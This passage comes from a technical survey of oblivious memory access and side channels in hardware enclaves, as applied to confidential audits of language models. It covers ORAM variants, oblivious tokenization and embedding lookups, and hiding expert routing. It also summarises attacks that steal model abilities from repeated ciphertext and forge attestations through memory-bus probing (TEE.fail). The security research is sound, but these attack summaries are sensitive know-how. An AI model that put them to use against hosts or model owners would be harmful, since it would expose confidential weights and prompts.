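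The 68 blocks do not include reads of the position map. The map is a table with 65,536 entries, so reading only the needed entry would leak which block the client is looking up. Scanning the whole map avoids this and reads fewer blocks than scanning the original table. Each entry is a 16-bit leaf number, so a 64-byte block holds 32 entries and the scan reads 2,048 blocks. Storing the map in a second, smaller ORAM reduces this further. A tree for 2,048 blocks has 12 levels, so an access reads 48 blocks, and its own position map fits into 64 blocks, which the client can scan. A lookup then reads 68 + 48 + 64 = 180 blocks in total, before any work on the stash.

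### Circuit ORAM

Path ORAM assumes that the client can work on its stash unobserved. If it can't, the client must also handle the stash obliviously, and Circuit ORAM makes this easier. Circuit ORAM finds an entry in the same way as Path ORAM but evicts blocks in a separate step. After each access, it chooses two further paths by a rule that does not depend on the data. On each path, it scans the block labels to plan which blocks can move down, then moves them in a single pass, holding only a few at a time.

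In *ZeroTrace*, Sasy, Gorbunov and Fletcher (2018) built both Path ORAM and Circuit ORAM for Intel's SGX enclaves. Circuit ORAM uses buckets of two blocks, so one path has 34 blocks and three paths have 102, which is 50% more than in Path ORAM. But its stash needs only 10 places, compared with the 90 they gave Path ORAM.

| Method | Blocks read per lookup in a table of 65,536 entries | Work not included |
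|---|---|---|
| Full scan | 65,536 | None |
| Square-root ORAM, stash of 256 | 257 | A reshuffle of 65,792 blocks every 256 lookups |
| Path ORAM | 68, all rewritten | Position map and handling of a large stash |
| Circuit ORAM | 102, all rewritten | Position map and handling of a small stash |

### The logarithmic lower bound

In 1996 Goldreich and Ostrovsky proved that general-purpose ORAM needs, on average, at least on the order of log N physical accesses for each real access to a memory of N blocks. For 65,536 entries, log₂ N is 16, but this isn't an exact minimum because the theorem gives only the growth rate and leaves a constant factor open. Path ORAM's 68 blocks are consistent with this bound.

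Twenty years after the 1996 proof, Elette Boyle and Moni Naor pointed out that it covered only methods that move blocks around whole, without any cleverer encoding, and that are secure against observers with unlimited computing power. Larsen and Nielsen (2018), in *Yes, There is an Oblivious RAM Lower Bound!*, removed both restrictions for memory that has to answer each request before it knows the next. They proved a lower bound on the order of log(nr/m), where n is the number of blocks, r the number of bits in each, and m the number of bits the client can store privately. The bound applies even to an ORAM that answers a third of all requests wrongly.

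Their proof counts how often a program returns to memory it used earlier. Suppose a program writes 1,000 random values and then reads them back. Except for whatever fits in the client's private memory, the reads have to return to places where the writes left information. An observer can count these returns, so a program that never reads its values back must produce about as many, or the observer could tell the two apart. The same argument works for runs of 2, 4, 8 and more operations, up to the whole sequence. Each return counts towards only one of these lengths, so the totals for the lengths can be added together. There are about log N lengths, and each requires a number of returns proportional to the total number of operations, which gives about log N returns per operation.

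Komargodski and Lin extended the result to ORAMs that fetch several entries in one large block, where the earlier bounds became trivial. They also report a proof by Giuseppe Persiano and Kevin Yeo that the logarithmic overhead remains even if the access pattern only has to satisfy differential privacy.

Some of a language model's lookups fall outside these assumptions. Komargodski and Lin show that a program that knows all its requests in advance can do far better than the bound for small entries. A prompt's embedding lookups are known in advance, because the tokenizer has already produced all the token IDs. The bound also assumes memory that the program both reads and writes, whereas vocabularies and weights do not change during a test. *Is There An Oblivious RAM Lower Bound For Online Read?* (Weiss and Wichs, 2018) studies the read-only case and finds that proving a similar bound would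 require a breakthrough on one of two other hard problems, so the question is still open. Finally, the bound concerns memory that can serve any program, but dense matrix multiplication is already oblivious and needs no ORAM.

### Why an enclave needs double obliviousness

ORAM's designers assumed the client would run on the user's own computer, where nobody could watch it handle the position map and the stash. In an enclave, the client runs on the host's machine. Encryption hides the contents of the position map, but if the client reads the record for entry 5 directly, the host can see which record it read, and the random paths through the tree no longer hide which entry the client is accessing.

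In *Oblix*, Mishra and colleagues (2018) called the solution double obliviousness. Both the accesses to the large external memory and the client's accesses to its own working memory inside the enclave must be oblivious. Their system searches an encrypted database. The client caches recently used items, so even a missing external read could reveal that an item was already in the cache. Oblix makes a dummy read in such cases, unless an observer could have predicted the outcome anyway. It still returned the top ten results from a database of about 16 million records in 12.7 milliseconds.

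In Sasy and colleagues' description of Path ORAM, the client scans the whole position map and uses conditional moves to pick out one leaf number and replace it. The number of entries in the stash depends on past requests, so they fixed the stash at 90 places and process empty places exactly like full ones. The client scans the entire stash to find a free place for every block on the path, and scans it again for every block it writes back.

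With 68 blocks on the path, this comes to 68 × 90 = 6,120 conditional copies in each direction, plus 90 to find the entry, or 12,330 in all. Path ORAM reads about 960 times fewer blocks than a full scan of our table, but by this count it needs only about five times fewer copying steps, even with the position map excluded. The count slightly understates Path ORAM's advantage, because the stash is small enough to stay in the processor's fastest memory. Still, ORAM's advantage over a scan in an enclave is much smaller than the difference in blocks read, and it grows with the size of the table. For 10 gigabytes of data in 1-kilobyte blocks, where a full scan would be impractical, Sasy and colleagues measured 3.4 milliseconds per request.

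Double obliviousness also changes which ORAM is best. Zheng and colleagues started from a hierarchical design that was fast because its client did much of the work in private memory, without hiding its accesses. When they replaced that memory with an oblivious one, a single lookup there took longer than a full access in their finished system, so they had to design new hash tables. Hierarchical ORAM keeps its data in long continuous stretches, which suits processor caches. Their system computed shortest paths in a graph up to 44 times faster than an earlier doubly oblivious system based on trees.

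In a confidential virtual machine, the working memory and the large tables belong to the same protected machine, and the host can observe which pages and cache lines it accesses in either. Programmers therefore have to treat every memory access as visible and only the processor's registers as private. They can build on a Path ORAM library in Rust, published by Peters and Lewi, that uses the oblivious stash from Oblix.

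### From the algorithm to the compiled program

A proof of obliviousness applies to an algorithm as written, but the machine runs a compiled program whose reads and writes can differ. Compilers optimise programs for speed while preserving their results, and most are not designed to preserve access patterns. A compiler may delete a dummy read because the program never uses its value, or replace the mask formula with a branch because the formula is equivalent to a choice between two values. Either change would keep the program's results correct but make it no longer oblivious.

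To avoid relying on the compiler to preserve obliviousness, Sasy and colleagues wrote their client's basic operations as processor instructions and switched off all optimisation for that code. This is practical for a small ORAM client, but far less so for the software that runs a language model. Qu and colleagues prove that their neural-network system is oblivious at the algorithm level, but state that they do not claim the same for the whole compiled program after optimisation.

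The parties to an audit can test the compiled file directly by recording the memory addresses it uses for many pairs of inputs. Attestation identifies the compiled file rather than the source code, so they can confirm that the file they tested is the one that runs in the audit. If two inputs with the same public facts produce different addresses in a program that should always use the same ones, the program is not oblivious. ORAM is harder to test because its addresses change at random from run to run, so only statistics over many runs can reveal a pattern. Passing either kind of test does not prove that a program is oblivious, because an untested pair of inputs could still reveal a difference.

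The processor can add memory accesses that the program doesn't specify. To save time, it predicts which way a branch will go and starts on the instructions that follow. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but the data it fetched remains in the cache. A loop that should stop at the end of a table may briefly run past it and use a secret value as an address, even though the program as written never would. Some processors also scan memory for values that resemble addresses and fetch the data there in advance, which can defeat even careful constant-time code. Zheng and colleagues treat leaks from speculative execution as flaws that manufacturers will patch, and assume that operators install the patches promptly. In an audit the operator is the host, so the auditor has to check the processor's firmware version in the attestation before sending any questions.

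## Running neural networks obliviously, and the cost

Putting all of a neural network's memory behind an ORAM would hide its access pattern, but it would add a large overhead, mostly for no benefit, because the dense layers are already oblivious and perform most of the computation. *PRIVADO* (Grover, Tople and colleagues, 2018) cites a figure of over 90% for many image-recognition networks. The remaining parts are a small number of branches, the table lookups that language models need, and the shortcuts that skip part of the computation.

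### Removing the branches

In 2016 Olga Ohrimenko and colleagues rewrote five standard learning algorithms by hand to run obliviously in Intel SGX enclaves. One was a neural network that recognised handwritten digits. Grover and colleagues report that obliviousness added about 0.3% to its running time.

Grover and colleagues then showed that a network without such changes can reveal which of its neurons are active. Most image networks of the time passed the results of each layer through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The Torch library did this with an "if" statement that wrote a zero only for negative numbers. If three neurons produce 0.7, −0.2 and 1.5, the program writes a zero only for the second, so an observer can tell that the other two are active.

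They tested two small networks, one that read handwritten digits from MNIST and one that sorted small colour pictures from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. They assumed the host could also submit images, and trained a simple classifier on the access patterns from 10,000 images. The classifier correctly identified the class of an encrypted image 97% of the time for digits and 71% for pictures, compared with 99% and 79% for the networks themselves, so the host could learn almost as much as the user. This was a worst case, because the host had a record of every address. Even so, the host learned only which of ten classes the image belonged to, not what it looked like.

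In the layers that Grover and colleagues examined, every secret-dependent branch either assigned a value to a variable or did nothing. A tool could therefore find these branches automatically and replace each one with a conditional move. They converted 11 image networks with between 62,000 and 61 million weights, and the instructions and memory addresses they recorded were the same for all their test images. The change added about 1% to the running time. The total overhead averaged 17.18%, mostly because SGX had only about 90 megabytes of usable protected memory at the time and had to keep swapping parts of the larger networks.

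The tool could miss some branches. Grover and colleagues judged the sigmoid function safe from its formula alone, but Spielman and colleagues later found that the exponential routine it relies on can contain branches. The networks were also tiny by current standards, and the largest had less than 1% as many weights as an 8-billion-weight language model. The main finding still applies, because the dense layers of a language model also consist of matrix multiplications and short formulas.

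### An oblivious tokenizer

Language models also use lookup tables, and a conditional move hides a lookup only if the program reads the whole table. The tokenizer of Llama 3.1 has 128,000 vocabulary entries and about 280,000 merge rules, and it makes about 15 lookups for every token it produces. At 16 bytes per entry, scanning both tables for every lookup would require reading about 100 megabytes per token.

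Lee and colleagues, who built the oblivious tokenizer OTRO, first measured the standard alternatives on this tokenizer.

| Method | Slowdown of the tokenizer |
|---|---|
| Circuit ORAM | 19.3 times |
| Square-root ORAM | 114.1 times |
| Square-root ORAM, leaving out the reshuffles | 3.6 times |
| Ordinary tokenizer moved to the GPU | 631.7 times |

They also report that the TDXRay team measured slowdowns of 53 to 369 times with a less carefully tuned tree ORAM. Tokenization normally takes only 3 to 10% of the time a user waits for the first token of an answer, so the effect on that wait is smaller. Circuit ORAM still made that wait about three times as long on average and five times as long in the worst case. The GPU did badly because GPUs are fast when they do the same thing to many items at once, but here each merge depends on the one before, and different words take different paths through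 the code.

Square-root ORAM would be fast enough if lookups didn't have to wait for its reshuffles, and OTRO removes that wait by reshuffling in the background. It keeps many copies of the tokenizer's tables, each shuffled into its own secret order. One copy serves 16,000 lookups, enough for about 1,000 tokens of Llama text, and then OTRO switches to the next copy while the processor reshuffles the used one. This works because the tables never change while the model is running. If the program also wrote to them, it would have to apply every change to all the copies.

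A lookup then works like this:

1. The tokenizer has a piece of text or a pair of tokens to look up. An ordinary hash table would already leak here, because it reads memory at an address computed from the text. OTRO instead computes an entry number with a keyed hash, entirely in the processor's registers.
2. A secret permutation, also computed in registers, turns the entry number into a position in the current copy. This replaces the position map of a tree ORAM.
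3. OTRO scans the stash, as in ordinary square-root ORAM, and reads either the right position or a dummy.
4. It reads a group of 16 entries at that position and compares all of them with the text or pair it is looking for.

The vocabulary and the merge rules share one table, so the host cannot tell which kind of lookup is happening. Lee and colleagues prove that these lookups are oblivious, revealing only how many there are. They also had to switch off two shortcuts in the ordinary tokenizer because both reveal something about the text. One caches recently split words, and the other skips the merging when a whole word is already in the vocabulary.

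### Hiding the reshuffles behind the GPU

A prompt of 100,000 words would use up 111 copies of Llama's tables, which would take up 6.6 gigabytes of memory. To reduce this, OTRO splits the prompt into chunks of about 1,000 words. While the GPU processes one chunk, the main processor tokenizes the next and reshuffles any used copies. OTRO then needs only 29 copies, which take up 1.6 gigabytes.

The scheme works only if the processor can reshuffle copies at least as fast as the GPU's appetite for tokens uses them up. In symbols, the condition is

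R × s ≥ τ × P,

where R is the number of copies reshuffled per second, s the number of lookups each copy serves, τ the number of lookups per token, and P the number of tokens the GPU processes per second. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, P is 25,000 and τ is 15.5, so the GPU needs 387,500 lookups a second. That uses up 24 copies, and the processor can reshuffle 28. Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights is a smaller model with larger tables. The GPU gets through its text so quickly that it would use up 48 copies a second, while the processor can reshuffle fewer than 14.

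Lee and colleagues tested four models in an Intel TDX virtual machine with 64 virtual processors and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. With prompts of 2,000 words, the protected versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B took 1.8 to 2.1 times as long as the unprotected versions to produce the first token. The gap closed as prompts grew, and at 100,000 words the protected versions were 2 to 4% faster. Gemma 3 4B remained slower when protected, taking 1.4 to 1.9 times as long with prompts longer than 16,000 words.

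Gemma 3 12B avoided this failure because the GPU works more slowly on long texts. The published rates, which are for short texts, imply that the model would use up 16.6 copies a second, more than the 13.6 the processor can reshuffle. At 100,000 words, the measured waiting time implies that it uses only about 10 copies a second.

The oblivious tokenizer, OTRO, beat an ordinary one only because it overlapped tokenization with the GPU's work, whereas the ordinary system tokenized the whole prompt before the GPU started. Without the overlap, OTRO added 24 to 71% to the wait at 100,000 words. An unprotected tokenizer could use the same overlap and would then presumably be slightly faster than OTRO. Obliviousness still adds overhead, but the result shows that it need not delay long prompts noticeably.

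Audit questions are usually short, so the figures for 2,000-word prompts are more relevant than those for 100,000. The extra wait at that length was about an eighth of a second, which would add about 20 minutes over 10,000 questions asked one after another. That hardly matters in an audit. Throughput matters more, and in a test with many simultaneous requests to Llama, OTRO's throughput stayed within 2% of the unprotected system's. With 4,000-word prompts, OTRO completed about 4.4 requests a second, while the TDXRay team's tree design completed about 0.85 however many requests were waiting. Every access to a tree ORAM changes the tree, so requests have to queue for it.

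Turning the answer back into text is easier to protect, because the model produces one token every few tens of milliseconds and a single oblivious lookup takes far less time. Lee and colleagues used an ordinary Circuit ORAM for this step. It needs at most 68 megabytes, and the time between tokens stayed within 1% of normal.

### What the tokenizer still leaks

OTRO hides which entries the tokenizer reads, but not how long the prompt is. Lee and colleagues measured how much the length reveals, using 20,000 real prompts from users of a chat service. Identifying one prompt chosen at random from the 20,000 takes log₂ 20,000 ≈ 14.29 bits. An observer who has the complete list and sees only the prompt's length in bytes gains 8.75 of those bits on average, which leaves the equivalent of about 46 equally likely prompts.

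The number of lookups would reveal another 3.94 bits and leave about three candidates. OTRO pads the number to a multiple of 1,600, which cuts this leak to 0.01 bits. The length remains visible, and it identifies long prompts better than short ones because fewer of them share the same length. For prompts of more than 500 bytes, the length alone left about two candidates.

This leak is most serious when the auditor's questions come from a list the developer already has, such as a public benchmark, because the developer could use the questions' lengths to confirm which ones the auditor used. The developer learns little from the lengths of questions it has never seen.

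The merging step has a smaller leak. It works on each word in a short stretch of memory, and the accesses there can reveal at most the word's length and how many tokens it becomes. Lee and colleagues treat these as already known from the length of the prompt. That seems wrong, because a prompt's total length does not show how long each word is, and a list of word lengths could identify a known sentence much more precisely than the total. For typical words the memory spans only a few cache lines, so an observer may see less in practice. Lee and colleagues leave a fully oblivious merging step to future work.

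An auditor with the developer's tokenizer may be able to avoid the problem by tokenizing its prompts before sending them to the enclave. *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning* (Umar, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) assumes that users tokenize their text on their own trusted device and send only encrypted token IDs. It notes that even developers of proprietary models typically publish their tokenizers, so that customers can estimate what a prompt will cost. If the auditor did the same, the host would not see the prompts being tokenized, but the enclave would still have to turn the answers into text if a program inside it scores them.

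### Looking up embeddings

If the model runs on the main processor, the embedding lookup needs protection as well. Umar and colleagues analysed an entire language model for leaks through memory accesses and branches, and concluded that this lookup is the main challenge. They found that the other layers were either already secure or could be protected with little overhead.

Umar and colleagues compared three methods in an Intel SGX enclave. The program can scan the whole embedding table, put the table in an ORAM, or compute each embedding from the token's ID without a table. To compute an embedding, it applies a set of hash functions to the ID and passes the resulting numbers through a few dense layers. The memory addresses used in this computation don't depend on the secret ID. Developers rarely use this method because it is slow. In the tests on recommendation systems, it was 20 to 25 times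 slower than an ordinary lookup.

ORAM made the lookup about 200 times slower for a prompt of 256 tokens, but it slowed GPT-2 as a whole far less because the lookup is a small part of the computation. With computed embeddings, GPT-2 ran up to 1.32 times faster than with ORAM when reading a prompt and up to 1.07 times faster when generating an answer. GPT-2 with computed embeddings took 2 to 5% longer than with no protection.

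However, computed embeddings don't suit an audit, because an auditor needs to test the model the developer sells. Umar and colleagues had to replace part of the model and fine-tune it, which produced a different model, even though it predicted text about as well as the original.

A scan leaves the model unchanged, and for a large model it adds little to the data read per token. A table with 128,000 rows of 4,096 two-byte numbers takes up about 1 gigabyte. A model with 8 billion weights at the same precision already reads about 16 gigabytes for every token it generates, so scanning the table would add about 7%. When the program processes a prompt, it can pick out the rows for all the tokens in a single pass.

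During training, the program has its samples in advance, so it can work out which embedding-table rows it will soon need together. *LAORAM* (Rajat and Wang, 2021) uses this to make Path ORAM more efficient for embedding tables, including one with the dimensions of the language model XLM-R's. This is a practical case of the exception Komargodski and Lin described to the logarithmic bound.

### Skipping neurons without showing which

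Some networks have one layer so wide that programmers avoid computing all of it. Qu and colleagues built TENNOR to train such networks obliviously inside Intel TDX, on CPUs alone. Their largest network assigns Wikipedia articles to 325,056 categories, with one output neuron per category. For each article, ordinary software updates only the few neurons likely to respond, and which neurons it updates reveals something about the article.

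TENNOR sorts the neurons into buckets with a hash function that tends to put similar neurons together. Training on a batch of 32 examples then goes as follows:

1. For each example, the program works out a fixed number of buckets that probably contain the relevant neurons. In the smallest test it chose 27 buckets per example, or 864 requests for the batch.
2. It puts the requests in an oblivious hash table.
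3. It reads every bucket of neurons in order. For each one, it checks the corresponding requests and uses branch-free selection to copy the neurons to those that asked for them.
4. It trains the copies, merges duplicates with an oblivious sort, and writes all the buckets back in the same order.

The host sees the same complete pass over the neurons for every batch. Qu and colleagues compared TENNOR with similar software that kept its neurons in a Path ORAM.

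| Output neurons | Path ORAM, one thread | TENNOR, 44 threads | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,938 | 2.6 hours | 248 seconds | 37 times |
| 92,814 | 16 hours | 696 seconds | 83 times |
| 325,056 | 208 hours | 1,578 seconds | 470 times |

The times are for a single batch of 32 examples. One pass through the largest dataset would take an estimated 24,364 hours, or nearly three years. Part of the speed-up comes from running on many threads, which the Path ORAM version could not do. With eight threads, TENNOR was 14 to 157 times faster. But the Path ORAM version left some accesses unprotected, so a fully oblivious one would have been even slower.

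Path ORAM may also be the wrong baseline, because a program could compute the whole output layer, which is already oblivious. In the largest network each output neuron has 128 inputs, so the layer has about 42 million weights, and applying them all to 32 examples takes about 1.3 billion multiplications. Qu and colleagues considered computing the network's first layer in full to hide which inputs are non-zero. That takes about 6.6 billion multiplications for the same batch, and by their measurements it would add about one second at most. Computing the output layer in full, including the training updates, should therefore take seconds rather than 26 minutes. At these sizes, hiding which neurons the program skips seems to take far more time than skipping them saves.

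The facts TENNOR treats as public include the positions of the non-zero inputs, the network's architecture, the batch size, the number of buckets and the number of training steps. For most audits, it is better to switch skipping off and compute everything. TENNOR would be of little direct help to an auditor who wants to fine-tune a model obliviously, because Qu and colleagues tested it only on networks with a single hidden layer.

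### Hiding which experts a model uses

Computing everything adds more overhead in a mixture-of-experts model, which saves most of its computation by running only a few experts on each token. The simplest oblivious method is to run every expert on every token and multiply the unwanted results by zero. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoMoE*, calculate that this takes 15 times as much expert computation in a Qwen model that uses 4 of 60 experts. For gpt-oss-20b, which uses 4 of 32, the factor is 8.

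ORAM does not help, because the experts are few and large. Ding and colleagues point out that a single expert does not fit in the processor's cache. A Path ORAM for 64 experts would have seven levels and read 28 expert-sized blocks per access. A model that uses six experts per token would read and rewrite 168 blocks, whereas a full scan reads only 64.

Zhou and colleagues give every expert the same number of tokens, whatever the router decides. If a prompt has 120 tokens and each goes to 4 of 60 experts, there are 480 assignments, or 8 per expert on average, so every expert processes exactly 8 tokens. An expert assigned fewer than 8 also receives dummy tokens, and one assigned more drops those for which the router was least confident. With this rule, models with up to 16.4 billion weights kept 99.2% of their original accuracy on average, while dropping tokens at random reduced accuracy by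 up to 7%. The models ran 2.8 to 3.5 times faster than when every expert processed every token.

That work used cryptographic methods instead of an enclave, so the user and the server could compute the answer jointly without seeing each other's secrets. The balancing rule could also work in an enclave, but it has two drawbacks for an audit. First, dropped tokens slightly change the model's answers, so the auditor would again be testing a different model. Second, when a model generates text for a single question, it processes one token at a time, so giving every expert an equal share means running all of them. The rule saves work only when the model processes many tokens together, for instance from many questions at once.

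Two other systems that hide the choice of experts also rely on cryptography. In *SecMoE*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) multiply each expert's weights by an encrypted 1 or 0 and add up the results, so that only the chosen expert remains to be run. Their models ran 1.3 to 3.8 times faster than with the best earlier protocol. The method still has to go through every expert's weights, and they used it only for models that choose one expert per token. *CipherGenome* (2026) describes a genetic sequence model with 15.1 billion public weights. The servers compute on data that stays encrypted, and padding the work in each layer brought the leak from routing close to chance.

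Nuriyev and Kulp suggest further defences, including dummy computation, random noise in the router and regularly renumbering the experts, but leave the overhead to future work. Noise in the router would alter the model under test. For an audit in an enclave, therefore, only running every expert, of the methods discussed here, both hides the routing completely and leaves the model's answers unchanged.

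### How much of an audit can run obliviously

Premise 3 of the strong claim for enclave audits is that the memory addresses the program accesses do not depend on secrets. The table shows what exists for each step.

| Step | Published oblivious method | Largest test |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenization and detokenization | OTRO, apart from the merging step | 12 billion weights |
| Embedding lookup on the main processor | Scan, ORAM or computed embeddings | GPT-2 |
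| Dense multiplication | None needed | Any size |
| Activation functions, choosing the largest value | Branch-free code | 61 million weights |
| Skipping inactive neurons | TENNOR, for training | 325,056 neurons in one layer |
| Expert routing | Balancing or selection, under cryptography only | 16.4 billion weights |
| Speculative decoding, shortcuts in attention | None known | None |
| The auditor's scoring program | None known | None |

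Premise 3 is achievable for a dense model that runs entirely on a GPU. OTRO protects the lookups on the main processor, and its overhead depends on the size of the tokenizer's tables, not the size of the model. A larger model keeps the GPU busy for longer, which leaves more time for the reshuffles to run in parallel, so the results for models with 8 and 12 billion weights should hold for larger dense models. The rest of the protection depends on the assumption that the host cannot see which addresses the GPU accesses in its own memory, because none of these systems makes the GPU's lookups oblivious.

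The assumption that the host can't see the GPU's accesses matters more for mixture-of-experts models, which include many leading models. Zhou and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 and Qwen3, and the 744-billion-weight model in Pour Demain's enclave test was also a mixture of experts. If a host could see the accesses, the auditor would have to either do 8 to 15 times as much expert computation or let the host see the routing, from which Nuriyev and Kulp recovered most of the text.

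Published methods can obliviously run each step of a dense model on a main processor, the setup used in the Attestable Audits prototype, if speculative decoding and similar shortcuts are switched off. Nobody has yet combined these methods in one working system. Grover, Umar and Qu and their colleagues all treat the model's architecture as public. To hide it, the developer would have to pad the model to a larger standard shape, which would add computation.

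The auditor's scoring program has received the least attention. A program that searches an answer for a forbidden phrase and stops at the first match reveals where the match was. Auditors could prevent this by using full scans and conditional moves, since answers are short and scoring takes little time compared with running the model. They could also score the answers on their own machines, as AVERI did in the Gemini pilot. This would hide the scoring from the host, but the developer would have to let the model's full answers leave the enclave, not just a score.

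## Leaks that oblivious memory access does not stop

An oblivious program hides its secrets from anyone watching memory addresses. But an observer can also measure how long the program runs, how much data it sends, how much power it draws and how its encrypted memory changes. Any of these signals could reveal secrets, which would violate Premise 4 of the strong claim for enclave audits, that no observable signal other than addresses carries secrets. Some attacks also undermine Premise 2, that the host cannot read memory, and the part of Premise 1 that requires genuine hardware.

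Some signals are easier to observe than others. According to *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026), anyone monitoring the network can see the length and timing of encrypted messages. Someone with a remote login to the host can see how much memory a confidential virtual machine uses, because ordinary monitoring tools display it. Observing most other signals requires full control of the host.

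### Message length and running time

Encrypting a message does not hide its length. Google's Private AI Compute, a cloud service that processes data from users' phones in enclaves, has this common leak. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group, reports that the service adds no padding, so an observer can infer the length of every request and response. The reviewers consider the leak minor by itself, but note that it could help someone guess the text, and suggest padding for especially sensitive uses.

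Obliviousness cannot stop length from leaking, because its definition treats length as public. Lee and colleagues took measurements on real prompts and found that length can reveal a lot to an observer who has a list of candidate questions.

The length of an answer can reveal how the model behaved. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous question in 30 tokens or answers it fully in 600. At 30 milliseconds per token, the refusal takes 0.9 seconds and the full answer takes 18. An observer who could time each answer could roughly estimate how often the model refused, regardless of the audit agreement's terms about the score. Padding every answer to 600 tokens would prevent this, but if the average answer is 200 tokens, it would triple the computation needed to generate them.

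In the procedure for the Gemini pilot, the auditor uploads all its questions together and receives the results at the end, so someone on the network cannot see the length of each question. But the host's hypervisor can observe the timing of a virtual machine's operations even when it cannot read their content, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out in *AMD SEV-SNP*.

NCC Group listed only one timing problem as a formal finding. Private AI Compute hides which user sent a request, but someone might identify the user by comparing the times of events at different servers. Anderson and colleagues rated the risk as medium and its exploitability as low. Google replied that the many simultaneous users make such matching difficult. An audit does not have many simultaneous users, but everyone involved already knows who the auditor is, so this leak would do little harm.

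### Instruction timing and power

A host that can pause an enclave after every instruction can also time each instruction. Park, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *DNN Latency Sequencing*, used such timings to recover the architecture of neural networks running in Intel SGX enclaves. Their average accuracies were 97.3%, 96.4% and 93.6% on randomly generated networks built with three common software libraries. For the first library, Darknet, they identified the number of layers, their types and several important settings with 99.2% accuracy, and finer settings with 90.9%.

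Making these networks oblivious would not have helped. An oblivious program protects the question by running the same instructions whatever the question is, but a network with more layers still runs more instructions, and different kinds of layers run different instructions.

The attack required control of the operating system, the ability to start runs of the network, and a copy of the program running in the enclave. A host could easily meet the last condition if the software has a reproducible build, but not if the developer keeps its inference code secret. The method times instructions on the CPU, so it does not directly apply to a language model whose layers run on a GPU.

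Power consumption depends on the values a processor handles as well as on its instructions, so two runs that access the same memory addresses can draw different amounts of power. Intel processors contain an energy meter that software can read. Park and colleagues cite two earlier attacks that used it. One recovered the architecture of networks running outside an enclave, and the other recovered weights from inside SGX, though only for networks that use the ReLU function. Intel has since updated its microcode, the processor's internal software, to blur the readings when SGX is switched on. The update makes such attacks harder for someone who has only a login, but not for someone who attaches instruments to the machine.

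### Repeated ciphertext

The memory encryption in current server processors is deterministic, which means that the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, give the general form as

c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m, with m = T(a).

Here v is the value, a its address, T a function that turns the address into a mask m, P the encryption under the enclave's key, and ⊕ bitwise XOR. The formula has no input that changes with every write, so an observer who sees the same ciphertext twice at one address knows that the program wrote the same value twice.

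Even the oblivious version of the eight-entry scoring table can leak in this way. When the program looks up subject 5, it multiplies every other entry by 0, so its running total changes only at entry 5. If the program writes the total to memory after each step, the ciphertext changes only at the sixth write, and the observer learns the subject even though the addresses are the same for every question. Keeping the total in a register until the end would avoid this, but a neural network produces far too many intermediate values to fit in registers.

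Yuan and colleagues used repeated ciphertext to imitate neural networks protected by AMD's SEV, so their attack concerns the weights, not the prompts. Ordinary networks already use fixed addresses, but their intermediate values still depend on the weights. These values often repeat because activation functions such as ReLU turn many different inputs into the same output.

The attacker in the study was a host with full privileges. It knew what kind of input the network took, such as chest X-rays, and whether the network classified things or predicted a number. It did not need the architecture, the training data or permission to send queries. A separate neural network used a record of which writes repeated to generate weights for a substitute model. A two-class task needed only one run of the original model, while a ten-class task needed at least ten.

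The table gives results for originals with a common image-recognition design called ResNet.

| Task | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 2 classes | 90–95% | 86–89% |
| Handwritten digits, 2 classes | 94–98% | 84–91% |
| Small photographs, 2 classes | 90–95% | 78–82% |
| Larger photographs, 10 classes | 90–95% | 68–73% |
| The same, with 21 substitutes voting | 90–95% | 91–94% |

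Yuan and colleagues summarise the substitutes' accuracy as 77 to 97%, which leaves out the fourth row. An attacker can also use a substitute as the starting point for ordinary copying, which means querying the original and training on its answers. Matching the original's accuracy this way took about 15% as many queries as there were examples in the original's training set, compared with at least 80% when starting from nothing.

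This attack steals a model's abilities, but the researchers did not recover the exact weights. They simulated most of the recordings because the tool for making them did not work with AMD's current firmware. For the largest type of network, a vision transformer, they assumed that only the attention layers were in the enclave and that the rest of the model was public. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens or more at every step, and the study does not show that a substitute could imitate that. It does show that fixed addresses are not enough to keep weights from influencing what a host sees. *CipherSteal* used the same channel against a network's inputs, which in an audit would be the auditor's questions.

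Yuan and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the intermediate values so that they no longer repeat. In an audit, this would slightly alter the model under test. Intel and AMD have instead stopped the host's software from reading the ciphertext. Intel's TDX returns zeros when outside software reads an enclave's memory. On current AMD processors, a virtual machine can require ciphertext hiding, which Asad and colleagues say closes this channel to the hypervisor. The leak remains on older AMD processors and wherever the feature is off. A person who connects a device to the memory can still see the ciphertext.

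| Hardware | Can the hypervisor see repeated ciphertext? | Can a person probing the memory see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Older AMD processors with SEV-SNP | Yes | Yes |
| AMD Zen 5 with ciphertext hiding | No | Yes |
| Intel TDX | No | Yes |

### Probing the memory bus

The memory bus carries data between the processor and its memory chips. An attacker can watch it with an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) used one to read addresses, which enclaves do not encrypt on the bus. Oblivious code is a good defence against that attack. The newer attacks use the encrypted contents, so fixed addresses do not stop them.

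In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe it in *TEE.fail* as the first such attack on DDR5, the current generation of server memory. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. They needed control of the host's operating system as well as physical access.

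Researchers recovered the key that an Intel processor uses to certify its attestations from a single signing operation. The machine was fully up to date by Intel's standard. With this key, they could forge SGX and TDX attestations on any computer and present an NVIDIA GPU's attestation from a different computer as their own. In one demonstration, a chat program for a language model passed both Intel's and NVIDIA's checks while running with no protection.

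For an audit, this is worse than a leak of individual secrets. The auditor would check a valid signature, see the expected software fingerprint and send its questions to an ordinary computer that could record them. The developer's key management service would make the same check and release the key that decrypts the weights. Hiding addresses would not help, because the oblivious program need not be running in an enclave, or running at all. Unless the parties accept only particular processors, the attacker can use a signing key from one genuine processor elsewhere and doesn't have to tamper with the machine they meant to use.

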